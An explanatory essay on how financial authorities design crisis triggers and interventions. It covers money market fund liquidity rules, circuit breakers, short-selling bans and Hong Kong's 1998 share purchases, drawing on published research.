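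Vagueness can work better when the authority could plausibly refuse a rescue. If lenders to a small bank put the chance of a rescue at 20%, they will charge almost the full price for their risk, and a run on that bank may do little damage elsewhere. By contrast, nobody believed that the United States could refuse to back $5.2 trillion of mortgages.

An authority can also be firm about one thing and silent about another. In 2012 the ECB said which bonds it would buy and on what conditions, and it set no limit on the amount. But it never published the interest rate at which it would step in, so traders had no particular rate to test. Paulson was definite about the size of his powers but vague about whom they would protect, which bondholders most wanted to know. If he had said in July 2008 that the government would pay bondholders in full and let shareholders take the losses, the companies could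 probably have borrowed more cheaply that summer. But their shares would have fallen even faster, and taxpayers would still have had to cover the bad loans.

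## Setting triggers that people will act on in advance

Before a crisis, an authority can publish the condition that will trigger its response. Officials then don't have to improvise and everyone else can plan, but some people will plan to act before the trigger is reached. If a rule may stop people from leaving a fund or a market at a known point, each person has a reason to leave before that point, and those who leave bring it closer for the rest.

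### A fund that may suspend withdrawals at 30%

A money market fund collects cash from companies and households, lends it for short periods, and lets investors withdraw on any working day. Suppose a fund has $10 billion, including $4 billion of liquid assets (cash, government debt and loans due within a week). If liquid assets fall below 30% of the total, its directors may suspend withdrawals or charge a 2% fee on them.

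The fund pays departing investors out of its liquid assets. If these start as a share *w* of the fund and the line is at *L*, the fund reaches the line once investors have withdrawn a share equal to

(*w* − *L*)/(1 − *L*)

Here that is about 14%, or $1.43 billion. At the line, the fund still has $2.57 billion of liquid assets, enough to pay 30% of the remaining investors. A fund that started with 35% in liquid assets would reach the line after withdrawals of only 7%.

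Suppose a company treasurer keeps $10 million in the fund to pay wages. She could move it to a fund that holds only government debt and pays 0.2 percentage points a year less. Moving for a month would cost her about $1,700, while a 2% fee would cost $200,000, so she should move if the chance of a fee is above one in 120. She may think there is a one-in-20 chance that other people's withdrawals will take the fund below the line, and a one-in-four chance that the directors will then charge the fee. That puts the chance of a fee at one in 80, so she leaves, even if she has no doubts about the fund's loans.

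The line also makes the fund's managers afraid to use the liquid assets they hold for emergencies. To pay out $1 billion without lowering the liquid share, they have to sell $600 million of less liquid loans along with $400 million of liquid assets. In a crisis, they would have to sell those loans at low prices, at the same time as other funds.

### American money market funds in March 2020

The example follows a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, adopted in 2014. It applied mainly to prime funds, which lend to banks and companies as well as governments. In September 2008, one prime fund lost money on Lehman Brothers' debt, and investors withdrew more than $300 billion from prime funds within days. The SEC's *Money Market Fund Reform; Amendments to Form PF* (2014) presented fees and suspensions as tools to stem heavy withdrawals. Once a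 fund's weekly liquid assets fell below 30%, its directors could suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days in any 90, charge a fee of up to 2% on them, or do both. Below 10%, they normally had to charge 1%.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the rule. Commissioner Kara Stein warned that investors would rush to withdraw as a suspension became more likely, and economists at the New York Federal Reserve published a model of such "preemptive runs". The funds' trade association, the Investment Company Institute, answered that "[t]heory and practice differ".

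The rule took effect in October 2016 and was first severely tested in March 2020. Between 9 and 20 March, investors withdrew $96 billion from institutional prime funds, about 30% of their assets. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, found that funds closer to the rule's liquidity threshold lost more. Funds with a liquid share 6.5 percentage points lower lost an extra 0.9% of their assets a day, about a third of the average daily outflow. In the month before the crisis, the liquid share had made no difference to withdrawals.

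Li and colleagues tested whether investors were just leaving the funds with the least cash. Funds also publish their daily liquid assets, which are a better guide to whether they can pay investors tomorrow but have no link to fees or suspensions. Daily liquid assets had no detectable effect on withdrawals. In 2008, before the rule existed, withdrawals hardly depended on weekly liquid assets and did not speed up near 30%. Li and colleagues also compared funds by how many of their loans happened to fall due during the crisis, which withdrawals could not have caused. Funds whose liquid share was higher for this reason lost less money to withdrawals.

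Cipriani and La Spada (2020), in *Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs*, compared dollar funds based in Europe that could impose fees and suspensions under a similar European rule with others that were exempt. The exempt funds lost 1.3 percentage points less a day, although the law let them hold fewer liquid assets. Households in American prime funds paid no attention to the threshold and mostly followed the institutions. Household funds lost 13% if the same company also ran a prime fund for institutions, and 2% if it did not.

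These comparisons rest on few funds. Only nine of the European funds were exempt. Among American institutional funds, the middle half had between 40% and 44% of their money in liquid assets, so a few unusual funds have a large influence on the results. When Cipriani and La Spada left out two funds with exceptionally high liquid shares, the estimated effect of a ten-point difference fell from 1.1 to 0.8 percentage points a day, and the evidence for it weakened. *Do liquidity limits amplify money market fund redemptions during the COVID crisis?* (Dunne and Giuliana, 2021) found the same pattern in a larger group of European funds during the worst weeks. From April 2020, the estimated effect was small, and just as strong in exempt funds.

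*Investor size, liquidity and prime money market fund stress* (2021), published by the Bank for International Settlements, poses a more serious challenge. It uses minimum investments to separate institutional funds with large investors from those with smaller ones. The funds with large investors lost 1.7 percentage points more a day, and the share of their assets that was liquid made little difference. Only smaller institutions withdrew more from funds with fewer liquid assets. Large investors may have left because they needed the cash, in which case many would have left regardless of the rule.

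The rule therefore probably made a serious run worse but did not cause it. Investors also withdrew about 30% of the money in institutional prime funds in two weeks in 2008, when the rule's threshold did not exist. But no fund in 2020 had suffered a loss like the one on Lehman's debt, so the rule may help to explain why a milder shock caused a run of the same size.

The effect on managers is easier to see. A typical institutional fund began with about 42% of its assets in liquid form. If it had met withdrawals of 30% from these alone, it would have ended at 17%. Yet only one fund fell below 30%, to 27%. Some longer loans came due, but managers also sold less liquid ones, and the funds with the heaviest withdrawals at first raised their liquid share. According to the ICI's *Previous Reform Made Prime Funds Less Resilient This Time Around*, investors withdrew more heavily once a fund dropped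 below 35%, which made the liquid assets below that level "untouchable". The association had dismissed this danger in advance, and it had an interest in blaming the rule instead of the funds. The one fund that fell below 30% neither suspended withdrawals nor charged a fee. Investors kept leaving, and in July it decided to close.

In July 2023 the SEC voted three to two to change the rule, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses SEC Amendments to Rules Governing Money Market Funds* (2023) reports. The SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023) removed the power to suspend withdrawals when liquid assets fell below the line, and ended the link between liquid assets and fees. It also raised the minimum share of its assets that a fund must hold in liquid form, to 25% for daily liquid assets and 50% for weekly ones. In a passage that Crane Data quotes, the SEC gave both reasons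 above: investors' incentive to withdraw and managers' reluctance to use their liquid assets.

The new rule also sets a trigger, requiring institutional prime funds to charge a fee when a day's withdrawals exceed 5% of the fund. The fee is based on what it would cost the fund to sell the same percentage of each of its holdings. A fund that lost 4.9% to withdrawals every working day for two weeks would shrink by 39% without charging anyone. During the run of March 2020, withdrawals averaged only about 3% a day.

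Huang and Keister (2025), in *Can Redemption Fees Prevent Runs on Funds?*, show in a model that a fee charged only in emergencies can cause an early run, just as a suspension can. The most dangerous run is of medium size, too small to set off the fee on the first day but large enough to force costly sales later. A very large run is less dangerous because it sets off the fee at once, so everyone who is leaving pays it. In stable markets, Huang and Keister would charge a smaller fee than the 2023 rule does, starting at a lower level of withdrawals. If loans may soon become harder to sell, the fee should allow for that future cost, but the 2023 rule does not do this. The drawback is that investors with ordinary needs for cash would pay more often.

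### China's circuit breaker in January 2016

A stock-market circuit breaker stops trading when prices move by a set amount. China's began on Monday 4 January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large companies, moved 5% from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, the market closed for the day.

On the first day the index fell 5% in the early afternoon, and the loss reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed from the pause. On Thursday the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and the loss reached 7% about two minutes after the pause. The authorities withdrew the circuit breaker that evening, after two early closures in four trading days.

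Investors had other reasons to sell that week: factory data were weak, the central bank was letting the yuan fall, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index had also fallen more than 7% in a day several times in 2015, without a circuit breaker. The speed of the last two percentage points of the fall is therefore better evidence than its size that traders were hurrying to sell before the circuit breaker closed the market. After the authorities withdrew the circuit breaker, the index fell about 5% on 11 January and about 6% on 26 January, but two days with the breaker and two without are too few to prove that it deepened the falls.

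*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains how a trading halt can pull prices towards the level that triggers it, even if nobody panics. In the model, some investors are more optimistic than others and borrow from them to buy extra shares. This is safe while the market is open, because the optimists can sell a little whenever prices fall. Once the market closes they cannot sell, and a large loss before it reopens could bankrupt them, so they have to sell shares and repay their loans before the halt. The pessimists will buy those shares only if the price falls to what they think the shares are worth.

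In a simplified example, optimists value a share at $101, pessimists value it at $99, and the price is $100. Trading will stop if the price falls to $95. Without this halt, the price would reach $95 only after news that lowered both valuations by $5. With the halt, the price when trading stops must match the pessimists' valuation, so news that lowers both valuations by $4 is enough to trigger it, even though the price would otherwise have fallen only to $96. If the valuations had started at $102 and $98, a $3 drop in both would have been enough.

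The extra fall comes as the price approaches the line, so prices swing more there and the market is more likely to cross it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In an earlier version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that a halt after a fall tends to lower share prices in general. The halt can still leave investors better off if much of the trading it prevents comes from mistaken beliefs, but it can leave them worse off if they were trading to share risk.

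The model fits China's 7% closure better than its 5% pause, because investors who cannot trade for the rest of the day have more reason to repay their loans than investors who must wait 15 minutes. After the pause, the market was only two percentage points from triggering the closure. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues also judge the two halts a failure.

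### Did the American halts have the same pull?

The American stock market halted trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, each time after the S&P 500 had fallen 7%.

| | China, January 2016 | United States, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First pause | 5%, for 15 minutes | 7%, for 15 minutes |
| Second step | 7%, closed for the day | 13%, for another 15 minutes |
| Closure for the day | 7% | 20% |
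| Days on which prices reached the first step | 2 | 4 |
| Of those, days on which they reached the second | 2 | 0 |

The 13-point gap between the American market's thresholds for a first pause and for closure probably helped. Investors who came back after a pause could expect to keep trading, and on 18 March the index finished the day above the level at which trading had paused.

The four halts provide little evidence on whether the first threshold, a 7% fall, itself drew the index down. On 16 March the index was already down 7% when trading opened, and on the 9th and 12th it fell that far within about six minutes. Futures had fallen overnight as far as their own limits allowed, so much of the selling reflected news that had built up while the market was shut. The index approached the threshold over several hours only on the 18th. A group of exchanges and securities firms reviewed the halts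 in 2021 and concluded that they had calmed trading and done no harm, though the exchanges were judging their own system. Chen and colleagues report that market data support their model's predictions. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Chen also asked whether the American market needed to stop so often during a shock that gave investors good reason to sell.

A better test would look at how prices behave near the line, at say 5% or 6% below the previous close, and compare this with falls of the same size on similar news in markets with no halt or a more distant one. If prices swing more only in the first group, the line is the likely cause. Such comparisons are difficult because a whole country usually has the same rule. Circuit breakers are the standard tool against runs in share markets, but Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, describe them as poorly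 understood.

### A checklist for choosing a trigger

Designing a trigger involves at least four choices. Each option has some advantage, and for each there is a sign that people have begun to exploit it.

| Option | The case for it | The sign that people are exploiting it |
|---|---|---|
| It brings help | People have less reason to leave | Firms hold less cash of their own, or acquire assets because the authority will accept them |
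| It blocks exit or makes it costly | It can prevent forced sales and protect those who stay | People leave faster as the line gets closer |
| One step | Everyone understands it | Heavy selling just before the line |
| Several steps | There is less to gain by beating any one of them | Reaching one step starts a rush to beat the next |
| Published | People can plan, and officials cannot hesitate or play favourites | Firms bunch just on the safe side of the line |
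| Discretionary | Nobody can aim at an exact point | Trading jumps before official meetings, or on leaks |
| Data that participants can influence | It is quick and measures the stress directly | Large orders move the figure, from traders who gain if the trigger goes off |
| Data that they cannot influence | It is hard to manipulate | Trading moves shortly before the figure comes out |

Offers of help have usually worked better. On 18 March 2020 the Federal Reserve announced that it would lend to banks that bought assets from money market funds, and it eventually lent about $58 billion, according to Anadu, Cipriani and colleagues (2022). Li and colleagues found that after the lending began on 23 March, institutional prime funds' daily flows improved by about 1.5 percentage points, and by more at funds with fewer liquid assets. European funds that invested in the same kinds of loans but could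 not use the scheme recovered more slowly. But investors withdrew another 11% between the announcement and the start of lending, perhaps because the Federal Reserve had not yet decided which assets it would accept. An authority should therefore have the terms ready before it announces help.

Some of that lending only helped funds stay away from the other trigger. In a survey by the ICI, funds said a major reason they sold assets under the scheme was to keep their liquid share well above 30%. Among institutional funds that used the scheme, the liquid share rose from 39.3% on 19 March to 44.4% six days later, even though investors were still withdrawing money. Help at a fixed price can also attract attackers if it might run out, as the pound's floor did in 1992.

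If an authority has to discourage exit, a fee may work better than a suspension. Dunne, Emter and colleagues (2023), in *Financial fragility in open-ended mutual funds*, found that Irish corporate bond funds that could charge departing investors lost less money in March 2020 than those that could only restrict withdrawals. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the investors they attracted. To check whether a threshold is driving people out, an authority can see whether they also react to a similar measure with no rule attached, as Li and colleagues did. If people react only to the measure with the rule, the rule is probably the cause.

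Several small steps work better than one large one only if they are far enough apart and none is much more severe than the one before. China's circuit breaker had two steps, but the second was close to the first and much more severe. A fund could instead raise its fee gradually, by 0.1 percentage points for each point that its liquid share falls below 40%. If the treasurer in the earlier example expects at most one more point of decline, waiting puts $10,000 at risk instead of $200,000, and she should leave only if the chance of that decline is above one in six. Fear of a much larger fall could still make her leave sooner.

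Publishing a trigger but leaving the response to someone's discretion can combine the disadvantages of rules and discretion. Under the 2014 rule, investors knew when to start worrying but not whether the directors would act. An authority that plans to provide help should normally publish the trigger and the terms, since people can't be reassured by help they don't know about. If it plans to charge an exit fee, it can publish the rule and charge everyone who asks to leave on the day the fund reaches the trigger, including those who asked earlier that day. This removes the advantage of being early within a day, but not the advantage of leaving the day before. Keeping the trigger secret would make it harder for investors to leave just before it is reached, but insiders could profit from knowing it and everyone else would have to guess.

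Choosing the data for a trigger involves a tradeoff between speed and resistance to manipulation. A fund's liquid share responds immediately, but investors lower it by leaving and managers raise it by selling loans. A trader who has bet on a market closing early can try to push a share index past the threshold for a halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a model that prices are pulled less toward the trigger if a halt depends on how much they are swinging rather than how far they have fallen, though traders can cause swings too. An average over time is harder to manipulate. A 10% plunge that lasts one minute changes an hour's average by less than 0.2%. But an average also reacts slowly to a real crash. If prices fell 10% and stayed there, the hourly average would take half an hour to show a 5% fall.

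## Restricting or opposing the speculators' trades

An authority can also act on the speculators' trades, either by forbidding them or by taking the other side. Unlike a trading halt, which stops everyone, a ban on short selling stops only people betting on a fall and leaves owners free to sell. Twenty countries restricted short selling during the financial crisis of 2008. Hong Kong took the other side in August 1998, when it bought the shares that hedge funds were betting against.

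Both measures need a justification, because short selling is usually useful. Someone who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, which moves the price closer to what the share is worth. The best argument for interfering is that short sellers can sometimes cause the losses they bet on.

### Selling because someone else has to sell

*Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) describes what happens when traders learn that a large investor must sell. In its example, with the quantities read as millions of shares, two funds each own 8 million shares priced at $116. One fund has to sell everything, perhaps because its lenders want their money back. Each million shares sold lowers the price by $1, and neither fund can hold more than 10 million.

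If the healthy fund waited, the fund in trouble would sell at an average of $112 and the price would fall to $108. The healthy fund would then buy 2 million shares, and the price would settle at $110. But the healthy fund can do better by selling its own 8 million shares at the same time as the other fund. The price then falls to $100, and both funds sell at an average of $108. Afterwards the healthy fund buys 10 million shares at an average of $105, and the price again settles at $110. This leaves the healthy fund $32 million better off than waiting, and the fund in trouble worse off by the same amount.

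The healthy fund may even be able to cause the trouble. Suppose the other fund's lenders will force it to sell only if the price falls to $108. The healthy fund can push the price that low by selling its 8 million shares at an average of $112. The forced sale then takes the price to $100, and the healthy fund buys its shares back at an average of $104, making $64 million. If the lenders instead let the other fund keep its shares, the healthy fund buys back at about the prices it sold for and loses almost nothing. As in a bet against a peg, the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss.

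Competition among predators limits the damage. With two predators and one fund in trouble, the price falls about $3.30 below the level where it settles. With 18 predators and nine funds in trouble, together owning as many shares as before, it falls only about 30 cents below that level, because each predator hurries to buy before the others. The model assumes that pension funds and other long-term investors never try to profit from these swings. If they recognised a forced sale and bought heavily at $109, the price would hardly overshoot.

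### How short sellers could bring down a solvent bank

A bank is more exposed to short selling than most companies because its lenders can withdraw their money quickly. Brunnermeier and Oehmke, in *Predatory Short Selling*, assume that lenders watch the bank's share price and withdraw money if its debt becomes too large compared with the market value of its shares. To repay them, the bank has to sell long-term loans at a discount, which makes its shares worth less.

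In one of their examples, with amounts read here as billions of dollars, a bank has loans that will pay $100 billion if it can keep them and debts of $68 billion, so its shares are worth $32 billion. Lenders will not let debt exceed 70% of the total value of debt and shares, and loans sold early sell for 60 cents on the dollar. The table shows what the shares are really worth after short sellers push their market value down to various levels.

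| Market value of the shares | Debt that lenders will accept | Loss on loans sold early | What the shares are then worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30bn | $68bn (no repayment needed) | None | $32bn |
| $28bn | $65.3bn | $1.8bn | $30.2bn |
| $24bn | $56bn | $8bn | $24bn |
| $20bn | $46.7bn | $14.2bn | $17.8bn |

A small attack fails. Traders who sell when the shares are valued at $28 billion have to buy them back at a higher price, because the bank's losses are too small to justify that valuation. Below $24 billion, the attack itself starts to do enough damage to the bank to justify the lower price, and the shares can keep falling until they are worthless. Selling every loan would raise only $60 billion, too little to repay the lenders, although the bank could have repaid them in full if they had waited.

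A bank with loans worth more than about $113 billion would be safe, since it could repay its debts even at 60 cents on the dollar. A bank with loans worth less than about $97 billion would break the lenders' limit even without short selling. Between those values, the outcome depends on what traders expect, as it does for a currency peg of middling strength. A large short seller makes the bank's position worse, as a large trader does in a currency attack, but a large buyer of the shares can offset this.

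Brunnermeier and Oehmke conclude that a ban on short selling could be worthwhile if it is temporary and covers only weak banks. For a strong bank, it would just make the shares harder to trade. Their argument assumes that the bank cannot raise new capital during the attack, and that lenders react to the share price even when they have better information. A ban would not stop existing shareholders from selling in a panic. A government guarantee of the bank's debts would stop lenders from leaving, whoever was selling the shares, but it would put taxpayers' money at risk.

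### What Britain and the United States prohibited in 2008

Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and the shares of other financial companies fell sharply. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) restricted short selling on the 18th, and the SEC followed that evening after the American market had closed. The SEC (2008) said that short selling was contributing to price falls "unrelated to true price valuation", and that financial companies were especially vulnerable because they depend on the confidence of the firms they trade with. Brunnermeier and Oehmke later made a similar argument.

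| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 19 September 2008 to 16 January 2009 | 19 September to 8 October 2008 |
| Companies covered | About 30 financial companies | 797 at first, 931 with later additions |
| What was forbidden | Creating or increasing a net short position, including through derivatives | Selling the shares short |
| Main exemptions | Short positions that already existed, and market makers | Market makers, including those trading options |
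| Disclosure | Short positions above 0.25% of a company's shares | Large investment managers had to report new short sales |

The FSA's *UK's Financial Services Authority Statement On Short Positions In Financial Stocks* (2008) and a trade-press report, *SEC and FSA ban short selling on financials*, describe the British rules. Market makers, which are firms that stand ready to buy and sell at any time, often have to sell shares they don't yet own, so both the SEC and the FSA let them continue.

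*Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) describes how hastily the SEC acted. It announced a ban on short selling the shares of 799 companies, but its list contained 797. It had overlooked many financial companies, and within days the exchanges also added General Motors and General Electric, which had large lending businesses. Eight companies asked to leave the list. Some were brokers and fund managers that may have feared looking hypocritical, since they earned money from short selling.

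In Britain, the fund manager Man Group asked to join the list of companies whose shares traders could no longer short. The Hedge Fund Journal's *The FSA's Ban on Short-Selling* reports fears that traders would otherwise sell Man Group's shares as a substitute.

### Trading became more expensive

A market is liquid if people can trade quickly without moving the price much. One measure is the bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which investors can buy a share and the lower price at which they can sell it. Beber and Pagano (2011), in *Short-Selling Bans around the World*, studied 16,491 shares in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009. Some countries banned short selling only for financial shares, others banned it for all shares, and others had no ban. The bans began and ended on different dates, and some applied only to naked short selling, which means selling shares without borrowing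 them first.

Spreads in the full sample averaged about four percentage points, and were almost two points wider under a complete ban. Much of that difference reflected the panic rather than the bans. Beber and Pagano therefore looked at countries that banned only financial shares, and controlled for each day's conditions. On this basis, a complete ban widened spreads by 0.46 points, which added $46 to the cost of buying and then selling $10,000 of shares. A ban on naked short selling widened them by 0.23 points. Comparing pairs of similar shares around the start of each ban roughly doubled these estimates.

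Regulators may have imposed bans when liquidity was about to worsen anyway. To test this, Beber and Pagano predicted each ban from earlier signs of stress in the country's financial system, such as the cost of insuring its banks' debts. The estimated effect was still 0.31 points. Spreads also narrowed when countries lifted complete bans. The exact figure depends on the method, but this pattern is hard to explain unless the bans did some harm.

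Boehmer and colleagues had better data for the United States, including almost every short sale on the main exchanges. They paired 727 banned shares with unbanned shares of similar size and trading volume. Among the largest quarter of banned companies, short selling fell from 28.2% of trading to 6.6%. The average gap between the prices investors actually paid and received rose from 0.29% to 0.76% of the share price, but only from 0.23% to 0.30% for the matched unbanned shares.

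Many fast computerised traders who supply liquidity were not registered as market makers, so the ban shut them out. They mostly traded shares in large companies, which may be why little changed for the smallest American companies. Beber and Pagano, by contrast, found that small companies suffered most. The two results may not conflict, because 62% of the days under a ban in Beber and Pagano's data come from Japan and South Korea, which had long bans on all shares, and only 1% come from the United States.

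The disclosure rules seem to have helped. Beber and Pagano found that spreads narrowed by 0.5 points or more where short sellers had to report their positions. But Brunnermeier and Oehmke warn that publishing positions quickly could help short sellers coordinate an attack on a weak bank. An authority could avoid this by collecting the reports privately, as some countries did.

### Bad news took longer to reach prices

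Under a short-selling ban, someone who knows a company is in trouble but owns none of its shares can't act on that knowledge. Prices should therefore react more slowly to news, especially bad news. If prices reflect news at once, their past movements shouldn't help predict the next one. Beber and Pagano found that share prices passed a statistical test of this in 53% of cases without a ban and in 39% with one. Shares under a ban also lagged more behind falls in the market than behind rises.

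A regulator might welcome the delay, since a slower fall in its share price gives a bank more time to find new capital. But anyone who buys the shares in the meantime pays too much, and investors who understand this may refuse to buy. Theorists therefore disagree about whether a ban should raise or lower prices.

### Did the bans hold up share prices?

On 19 September 2008, the first day of the American ban on short selling, the shares originally banned in Boehmer and colleagues' sample rose by 6.68% on average, against 3.48% for similar shares that were not banned. But on the same day the American Treasury announced the plan to support banks with public money that became the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Bank shares would have risen on that news even without the ban.

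If the ban had raised prices only by keeping pessimists out, prices should have fallen when the pessimists returned on 9 October. Prices did not fall then, and by the end of the year the banned shares had done about 30% better than the others. A bank rescue would produce a lasting gain like this. The shares that the exchanges added to the list later provide another test, because the rescue was already public when they were added. Those shares did not rise when the ban was extended to them, and they did worse than similar shares throughout the ban.

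The American ban could still have helped. In Brunnermeier and Oehmke's model, a ban that prevents a self-fulfilling run produces a lasting gain, because the bank doesn't have to sell loans at a loss. The gain should be largest for the weakest banks, but they also stood to gain most from the rescue. The companies added to the ban later included industrial ones, which a run by lenders would threaten less. The American data therefore can't show whether the ban saved any bank.

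Other countries provide a cleaner comparison, since most did not announce a bank rescue on the day of their ban. Beber and Pagano found that bans did not significantly support prices outside the United States, and in one comparison banned shares did worse. This is good evidence against broad bans, but weaker evidence against a ban limited to a few fragile banks, because the study did not separate weak banks from strong ones. A study that separated them, using countries where no rescue was under way, would test Brunnermeier and Oehmke's case much more directly.

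*What does academic research say about short-selling bans?* (Alderighi and Gurrola-Perez, 2020), written for the World Federation of Exchanges, reviews further evidence. A British study by Ian Marsh and Richard Payne found that the 2008 ban discouraged buyers as much as sellers, so the balance between them hardly changed and bank shares continued to fall. Another study found that during sharp falls, ordinary owners pushed prices down much more than short sellers did. The federation's members earn money from trading, so they have reason to dislike bans, but much of the research the review cites is independent.

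### Few traders moved to options

Traders who can't sell a share short may buy a put option, which gives them the right to sell it later at a fixed price. The firm that sells the option usually protects itself by selling the share short, so an exemption for market makers can let traders get around a ban. On 21 September the SEC (2008) kept this exemption, but told market makers not to sell short if they knew that doing so would increase a customer's net short position. Boehmer and colleagues remark that this mainly gave market makers a reason not to ask customers about their positions.

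But few traders seem to have used this route. Even if every remaining short sale in the largest banned shares had been a hedge fund's disguised bet, these bets would have made up only 6.6% of trading. Robert Battalio and Paul Schultz found that trading in options on the banned shares hardly changed, although those options became more expensive to trade.

Some traders may have shorted other shares instead. On 19 September short sales made up 30.4% of trading in the comparison shares, up from a usual 18%. But many options and futures were about to expire, which also increases short selling, and short sales averaged 17% of trading over the whole ban. The American ban therefore stopped most of the trades it was aimed at, but it still failed to support prices, probably because investors who owned bank shares had good reason to sell them.

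### Later bans

On 31 December 2008 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, told Reuters that the commission would not impose the ban again. He said of its effects, "The costs appear to outweigh the benefits." Britain let its ban expire two weeks later but kept the disclosure rule.

Other European regulators were less discouraged. France, Spain, Italy and Belgium restricted short selling of some financial shares in August 2011. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, Italy and Spain banned new short positions in all shares, and kept the bans until 18 May. Italy's regulator pointed out that reported short positions had grown from 1.19% of the market's value to 1.46% between 6 and 12 March. The increase was about one share in 370, while Italian share prices fell by more than a quarter over the same days. Such a small increase could explain the fall only if it had frightened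 many other investors into selling.

Britain did not join the ban, and its regulator said it had seen no evidence that short selling was driving the falls. Later comparisons with countries that had no ban have mostly found, as in 2008, that the shares covered by a ban became harder to trade and their prices got little lasting support.

South Korea banned short selling in November 2023 for a different stated reason. Regulators had found foreign investment banks illegally selling shares they had not borrowed, and wanted time to build a system to detect such sales. Small investors had long demanded a ban, and critics noted that an election was five months away. The main share index rose 5.7% on the first day and fell 2.3% on the second. In 2024, with the ban in force all year, it fell by almost a tenth while American shares rose strongly.

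The ban ended on 31 March 2025. Korean shares fell 3% that day, when investors were also worried about American tariffs, and then rose steeply later in the year. These moves don't show how the ban affected prices, because too much else was happening. The ban's value depends more on whether the detection system works and whether South Korea could have built it while honest short sellers kept trading.

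The United States could have tried a narrow ban in 2023. In March, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on a day when its shares fell by 60%, and in May short sellers profited as other regional banks' shares collapsed. Bankers asked for a ban, but the SEC did not impose one. The episode supports Brunnermeier and Oehmke's assumption that a falling share price can help set off a run. But Silicon Valley Bank had also lost heavily on its bonds, and the run there ended only when the government promised to protect every depositor.

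### The double bet against Hong Kong

Hong Kong has pegged its currency to the US dollar since 1983. When traders sell Hong Kong dollars, the monetary authority buys them with US dollars, and banks settle these trades from the Hong Kong dollar balances they hold at the authority. In 1998 these balances were so small that sales of a few billion Hong Kong dollars could leave banks short of cash, and they would then bid up the interest rate on overnight loans. The higher rate normally protects the peg by making it expensive to borrow Hong Kong dollars and sell them.

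High interest rates also hurt share prices, especially in a market full of banks and property companies. During an attack in October 1997 the overnight rate briefly reached about 280%, and shares lost almost a quarter of their value in four days. Funds that had borrowed beforehand and bet against shares, as Yam described, could therefore profit even if the peg held.

Each futures contract on the Hang Seng share index gained or lost HK$50 when the index moved by one point. Suppose several funds had together sold 50,000 contracts and borrowed HK$20 billion. A one-point fall would earn them HK$2.5 million. Even if they paid 5% a year and earned nothing on the borrowed money, the loans would cost them about HK$2.7 million a day. To break even, the funds would need the index, then at around 7,000, to fall by little more than a point a day.

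The earlier rule for attacking a peg can include this second bet. A trader sells if the chance of success is at least *t*/*D*, where *t* is the cost of the position and *D* the gain from a devaluation. If a fund is large enough for its own selling to push up interest rates, and this earns it *g* on its share bets, the chance needed falls to

(*t* − *g*)/*D*

With *D* at 10% and *t* at 5%, the fund needs a 50% chance of success to break even. If it also gains 4% on shares (*g*), it needs only a 10% chance, and if *g* is larger than *t*, it will sell even when it is sure the peg will hold. Raising interest rates increases *t* for anyone who has yet to borrow, but increases only *g* for a fund that borrowed in advance.

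### The government buys shares

When the selling resumed in early August 1998, the authorities eased the squeeze by buying Hong Kong dollars for the government's budget and leaving the money with the banks. But shares kept falling, and on 13 August the Hang Seng index closed at 6,660, about 60% below its peak of a year earlier.

The next day the government started buying shares and index futures. Over ten trading days it spent about HK$118 billion (US$15 billion) on the 33 companies in the index. On 28 August, when that month's futures expired, it bought almost everything sellers offered, and the index closed at 7,829. A fund that had sold 50,000 contracts at the low point would have lost about HK$2.9 billion. One that had sold at 8,000 would have made a small profit, but far less than it would have made two weeks earlier.

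The purchases alone held up the market only briefly. The index fell about 7% on the next trading day, when the government stopped buying. The losses, new rules and events abroad probably combined to keep the attack from resuming.

In early September the monetary authority promised to exchange banks' balances for US dollars at a fixed rate. It also let banks borrow overnight against a large stock of government paper, so selling the currency was less likely to leave them short of cash. This reduced *g* directly. Other measures required traders with large futures positions to report them and put up bigger deposits, and tightened enforcement against naked short selling.

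By then Russia's default was also making hedge funds close their bets, and American interest rates fell that autumn. The Hang Seng index was above 10,000 by the end of October. Nobody can say how much Hong Kong's own actions contributed, because the default and the lower rates also helped countries that had bought no shares.

### Objections to the purchases

Critics thought Hong Kong had given up its reputation as a free market. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said the government's share purchases had lost its monetary authorities some credibility. The purchases also made the government a large shareholder in companies it regulated, including the bank HSBC, which could tempt it to favour them.

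A more practical objection is that the government paid good prices to everyone who wanted to sell, including ordinary investors with no bet against the currency. It spent HK$118 billion to impose losses on the funds, and those losses may have been only a few billion. If the September rules had been in place in July, the double bet would have been much less attractive, and the share purchases might have been unnecessary. Some economists had proposed stronger guarantees for the peg after the 1997 attack. The authorities answered that they had to deal with the bets that existed in August, and that new rules would not have made those bets lose money quickly.

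The government dealt with the worry about its shareholdings by putting the shares under a separate company and, from November 1999, selling them to the public through a fund that tracked the index. The first sale raised about HK$33 billion, and by late 2002 the government had returned some HK$140 billion of shares to the market. It made a large profit, but this doesn't prove that the decision to buy was right, because the government could not have known in August 1998 that shares would recover so fast. A further fall of 20% would have cost it about HK$24 billion.

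### Why buying worked in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's share purchases took away the attackers' profit while leaving everyone free to trade. The American ban on short selling instead drove out traders who supplied liquidity, and it gave owners of bank shares no reason to keep them. In Brunnermeier and Oehmke's terms, Hong Kong acted as the large buyer that can offset a large short seller.

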